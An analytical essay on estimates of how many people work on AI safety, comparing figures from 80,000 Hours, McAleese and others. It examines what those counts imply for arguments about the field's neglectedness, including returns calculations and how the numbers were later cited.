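*Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, an annual survey of research in the field, puts the field's growth at around 20% a year. This is close to McAleese's 21% and to the 25% in *AI safety undervalues founders*, though the three are not fully independent, since McAleese used data from MATS. Growth of 20 to 30% a year still fits the evidence better than 40%. At 20 to 30%, the field would have roughly doubled between 2022 and 2025, rather than almost tripled.

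If the growth has continued, McAleese's list would total about 1,400 to 1,500 FTE by the end of 2026. That is still below "a few thousand", so the higher estimates depend mainly on people his method leaves out and on broader definitions of the work.

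## The number as evidence that the field is neglected

80,000 Hours uses its estimate to argue that one more person should achieve more in a career reducing existential risk from AI than in a crowded field that is equally important and tractable, because few people work on this risk and returns diminish as a field grows.

A headcount can help show that a field is neglected, but not that it is important or tractable. 80,000 Hours relies heavily on importance. Qureshi accepts in a footnote that factory farming seems even more neglected than AI risk in absolute terms, but still ranks AI risk higher, largely because of the potential scale of the harm.

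### What a larger count does to the argument

How much the count matters depends on how fast returns diminish. 80,000 Hours thinks they usually diminish logarithmically, so each doubling of a field produces the same amount of progress. If N people produce progress worth k × ln N, where k reflects the importance and tractability of the problem, then one more person adds about k/N. Someone who joins a field of 800 people would therefore achieve about half as much as someone who joins a field of 400.

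The table applies this to Hilton's revision from 300 to 400, to McAleese's 2025 count of 1,100, and to 3,000, which is one reading of Qureshi's "a few thousand". The last column makes the gentler assumption that progress grows with the square root of N.

| Change in the count | Fall in the value of one more worker (logarithmic returns) | Fall with square-root returns |
|---|---|---|
| 300 to 400 | 25% | 13% |
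| 400 to 1,100 | 64% | 40% |
| 400 to 3,000 | 87% | 63% |

Hilton, writing for 80,000 Hours, thought the change from 300 to 400 was too small to affect decisions, and the calculation supports him. A 25% fall matters only to someone who already found two options almost equally good. Other inputs are far less certain. For example, k depends directly on the chance of an existential catastrophe, and the expert estimates of that chance in his profile differ by a factor of more than 100.

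The later growth is harder to dismiss. Suppose a reader could instead join a field of 1,000 people working on a problem of equal importance and tractability. The reader would achieve 2.5 times as much in AI risk as in the other field if 400 people work on AI risk, but only a third as much if 3,000 do. Anyone who still relies on the 2022 figure for a close decision could easily make the wrong choice.

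Some critics doubt that a headcount can show how much extra resources would achieve. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact*, a post on the EA Forum, argues that diminishing returns are not enough to guarantee that extra resources achieve more in a less crowded cause. Returns can diminish at different rates in different causes, and the smaller cause may already have reached the point where extra resources add little. *Complications in evaluating neglectedness* (Oesterheld, 2020) similarly argues that people tend to measure the resources already invested because that is easy, but they need to know what the next unit would achieve, which is difficult to infer from the total.

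*Against neglectedness* objects that 80,000 Hours pays too little attention to how steeply returns diminish and to the traits of the person choosing a cause. It also argues that judging causes by neglectedness fails when progress does little good until a final step brings the work together. AI safety might be such a cause. If a partly solved control problem is nearly as dangerous as an unsolved one, the 400th worker adds little unless many more follow, and a small field is a reason for pessimism rather than an opportunity.

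In *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, McAleese fitted Lotka's law, a formula for how unevenly researchers publish, to posts on the Alignment Forum to see how the field's output changes with its size. If C people have published one post, about C/X^2.3 people have published X posts. With C at 80, about 16 people have published two posts and six have published three. Doubling C doubles the total number of posts, so by this measure returns don't diminish. But McAleese warned that more posts would not necessarily mean faster progress, which depends partly on whether researchers can divide large problems into parts and work on them separately.

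### Comparisons with work on AI capabilities

In the 2022 profile, Hilton compared the $50 million spent on reducing the worst risks in 2020 with the billions spent on capabilities. Much of the capabilities money pays for computer hardware, so the gap in staff is probably smaller. The comparison is relevant to whether safety research can keep up with the systems it is meant to make safe, but it doesn't help a reader choose between AI safety and, say, pandemic prevention.

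The $50 million figure is also badly out of date. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, expects to make about $1 billion in AI grants in 2026 from its main donor alone, according to its May 2026 hiring appeal, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. These grants may cover more than Hilton's "worst risks", but they total 20 times his figure for the whole field. If returns to money are logarithmic, an extra dollar now achieves about 95% less than it did in 2020. So the field has become much less neglected in money than in people.

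In his 2022 Twitter thread, Todd compared about 100 safety researchers with more than 100,000 researchers working on capabilities. In a footnote to his own 2022 count, McAleese objected that the capabilities figure should be far lower, because he would include only researchers who push the state of the art forward. He still thought that those researchers almost certainly outnumbered safety researchers.

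McAleese's objection is a good one. Todd's figure of 100,000 is about the size of the whole academic field as estimated in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*. Todd's ratio of 1,000 to one therefore compares everyone who works on AI with the few people whose declared purpose is safety. If only a tenth of the 100,000 advance the state of the art (a hypothetical share), the ratio to Hilton's 300 technical workers is about 33 to one, which is still a big imbalance but a much smaller one.

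### Comparisons with other causes

A reader of Hilton's announcement for 80,000 Hours asked him to add an estimate for at least one other cause, so that people could interpret his number. Later 80,000 Hours articles include comparisons. The 2025 profile compares the field with the Nature Conservancy, an environmental charity with 3,000 to 4,000 employees, and Qureshi adds the World Health Organisation, which has more than 8,000.

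These comparisons set a whole field against single organisations. Thousands of other organisations work on health and the environment, so the comparisons understate how many people work on those causes. But the Nature Conservancy's employees include accountants and fundraisers, while Hilton's estimate of 400 excludes such support staff.

The purpose of the work differs too. Hilton excluded people who reduce the chance of a war between great powers or improve how institutions make decisions, even though their work might make an AI catastrophe less likely. The same rule would exclude most of the WHO's 8,000 staff, because it would count only those working on threats that could permanently disempower humanity. The comparison shows that public health is a much larger field than AI risk, but not that existential risks to health receive more attention than existential risks from AI.

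One reader of McAleese's 2025 count went further, citing 690,900 full-time equivalent green jobs in the UK in 2023 and 16.2 million renewable energy jobs worldwide. Many of these people build, install or maintain equipment. The nearest equivalent in AI would be everyone who helps run reliable AI products, whom nobody counts as safety workers. A fairer comparison would be with researchers and campaigners who work on the most extreme climate risks.

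### How many people would be enough

Another reader of the announcement for 80,000 Hours wanted to know how many people *should* work on the problem. The reader could not tell from the profile whether the charity hoped for 500 people or 500,000, and thought a somewhat under-resourced field was very different from an extremely under-resourced one. The logarithmic model doesn't give an ideal number, because in it the value of one more person falls as the field grows but never reaches zero.

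McAleese answered that a few thousand FTE seemed the minimum, judging by the resources that similar problems had needed. He admitted that choosing a comparison was hard, since the Apollo programme took about 400,000 people and the law of gravitation took only Isaac Newton. He preferred recent technical projects with a specific goal, and used ChatGPT with web search to estimate how many people worked on them. A list of projects that made progress doesn't show how many efforts of the same size failed. One reader replied that having too few people would be much worse than having too many.

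If Qureshi's estimate is right, the field may have already reached McAleese's minimum, though by McAleese's own count it has not. Even then, the field could still be neglected, because the minimum is only the size below which failure seems likely, and more people could be useful above it.

### Research outside the count

80,000 Hours' early estimates of the field's headcount and budget helped convince Leech that AI safety was the best thing to work on. By 2020, Leech thought these estimates were too low. But *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* concludes that counting academics in neighbouring areas probably doesn't change the priority of the cause, because the field is still tiny compared with investment in capabilities and highly neglected for its importance.

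Several readers thought Leech had overstated academics' contribution. One argued that alignment, the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend, probably needs focused attention, and that people pursuing other goals won't help much with its core problems. This critic put the chance that Leech was roughly right about the relative contributions at about 30%, and guessed that effective altruists and their allies did about 70% of the work, weighted by value. The critic also noted that Leech had listed nine relevant academic contributions from two decades, and the critic considered two pieces of work from the safety community in 2019 alone more significant.

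Leech had already assumed that adjacent work was 80% less effective than focused work. Another reader thought that working on a relevant topic without caring about existential risk might make the work anywhere from 10% to 98% less useful. If 500 academics do such work alongside 400 direct workers, Leech's discount makes them equivalent to 100 direct workers, and the value of one more direct worker falls by 20%. With a 10% discount it falls by 53%, and with a 98% discount by about 2%. So this disagreement matters more than Hilton's revision did.

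Todd agreed with Leech's central point but said it applied to most of the causes 80,000 Hours considers. One reader gave the example of animal welfare, which nobody would call well resourced just because many academics study animals. If every cause receives the same proportion of indirect help, the ranking doesn't change. Todd thought the effect would be larger for causes that appear very small, so AI safety should look somewhat less neglected relative to climate change, but perhaps not relative to research on global priorities. Leech answered that the absolute level still matters, because safety researchers need to know whether thousands of capable people are about to join them.

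Neglect can also vary within the field. A reader who helped hospitals use AI for radiology wrote that every major company deploying such systems struggles with robustness and has strong commercial reasons to fix it. The reader also thought that over 90% of research on explaining AI decisions did little to reveal how the systems work internally, which left that narrower problem very neglected. Another reader pointed out that some parts of AI safety are complements, so success needs all of them. A field of 400 people could have plenty working on one essential part and almost nobody on another.

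The LessWrong commenter who objected to the phrase "directly working" was more worried about the effect of publicising the number. Concern about powerful AI was already growing among AI researchers, and the commenter feared that stressing how few people counted as working on the problem would create an "us-vs-them" mindset. The commenter proposed working out which kinds of research make the most difference to existential safety, and then building agreement on this outside the existing community. This would probably produce a larger, less striking number that more AI researchers could accept.

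### The shortage of senior people

The 1/N calculation treats every worker as identical. In 2022 Hilton listed mentoring as a bottleneck, and was very unsure how much time the 300 people in the field should spend on it. Four years later the problem is more obvious, because many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants while organisations struggle to find research managers and senior operations staff.

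If each mentor can supervise five people and every mentor is fully occupied, another junior researcher adds very little, however small the field is. One more experienced mentor could make five more junior researchers useful. The field can therefore be neglected overall even though the typical newcomer would add little to it.

Coefficient Giving extended the deadline on its hiring appeal because too few people had applied, and wrote that it routinely hires fewer people than it planned to. It hires some grantmakers straight from university, but can take only so many before it needs more experienced managers. One commenter on the appeal had stopped urging suitable friends to apply to such appeals because, in the commenter's view, thousands of very smart people put in a lot of effort only to learn that the organisation wanted someone else. Another called the application process humiliating and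 accused organisations of encouraging applications from people they would never seriously consider.

### How others have used the number

In *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, Leopold Aschenbrenner (2023) contrasted 300 alignment researchers with 100,000 capabilities researchers. The 300 came from McAleese's count of technical researchers, though Hilton's estimate of that group was about the same. Aschenbrenner noted that 30,000 people attended ICML, a machine learning conference, in 2021, and judged from this that at least 100,000 researchers worked on machine learning and AI in total.

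The body of the essay keeps McAleese's definition of full-time technical researchers, but the summary at the top shortens it to "alignment researchers". The essay also omits McAleese's range of 99 to 558. With that range, the ratio of "~300:1" could be between about 180:1 and 1,000:1, before any correction for the loose definition of capabilities research. However, Aschenbrenner was more troubled by the quality of the research than by the headcount, and thought that barely anyone was working on the core difficulties. He also saw the size of the machine learning community as a reason for optimism, since safety research could recruit from it.

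In an introduction to effective altruism, Todd used 300 as the number of technical researchers and said it was more likely to be too high than too low. Most later users were less cautious. By March 2024, a question on the EA Forum, *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety*, dated the figure of 400 to 2020, two years too early. A reader of Todd's newsletter remembered 80,000 Hours' number as 200 people in about 2021, but Hilton's first estimate was 300, in 2022. The 200 may come from the technical part of that estimate or from the lower end of his revised interval. A review of hiring in the field from spring 2026 credits Hilton's estimate to Todd and dates it to 2023.

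Some people have also used headcounts to argue against appeals for more staff. A commenter on Coefficient Giving's post extended McAleese's 2025 count to about 1,400 FTE, divided it by roughly 50 grantmakers, and got 28 workers per grantmaker. The commenter doubted that this ratio could be a bottleneck. A grantmaker there replied that 1,400 was probably too low and that the relevant number was how many people *could* work in the field if they had funding. Olson's 2026 Bloomberg column relied on her own count of company staff.

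Qureshi's newer estimate is changing in the same way. In *What do I mean by AI Safety?*, Sulzhenko quotes and links to her passage but inserts "(just)" before "a few thousand people". Longterm Wiki's *Safety Spending at Scale* (2026) changes the estimate more, citing 80,000 Hours for the claim that about 2,000 to 3,500 people worked full time on AI safety research in 2025. 80,000 Hours gave no such range and did not limit its estimate to research or full-time work. The wiki's automated check rated the claim only partly supported because, according to the cited profile, not all of these people focus on power-seeking AI.
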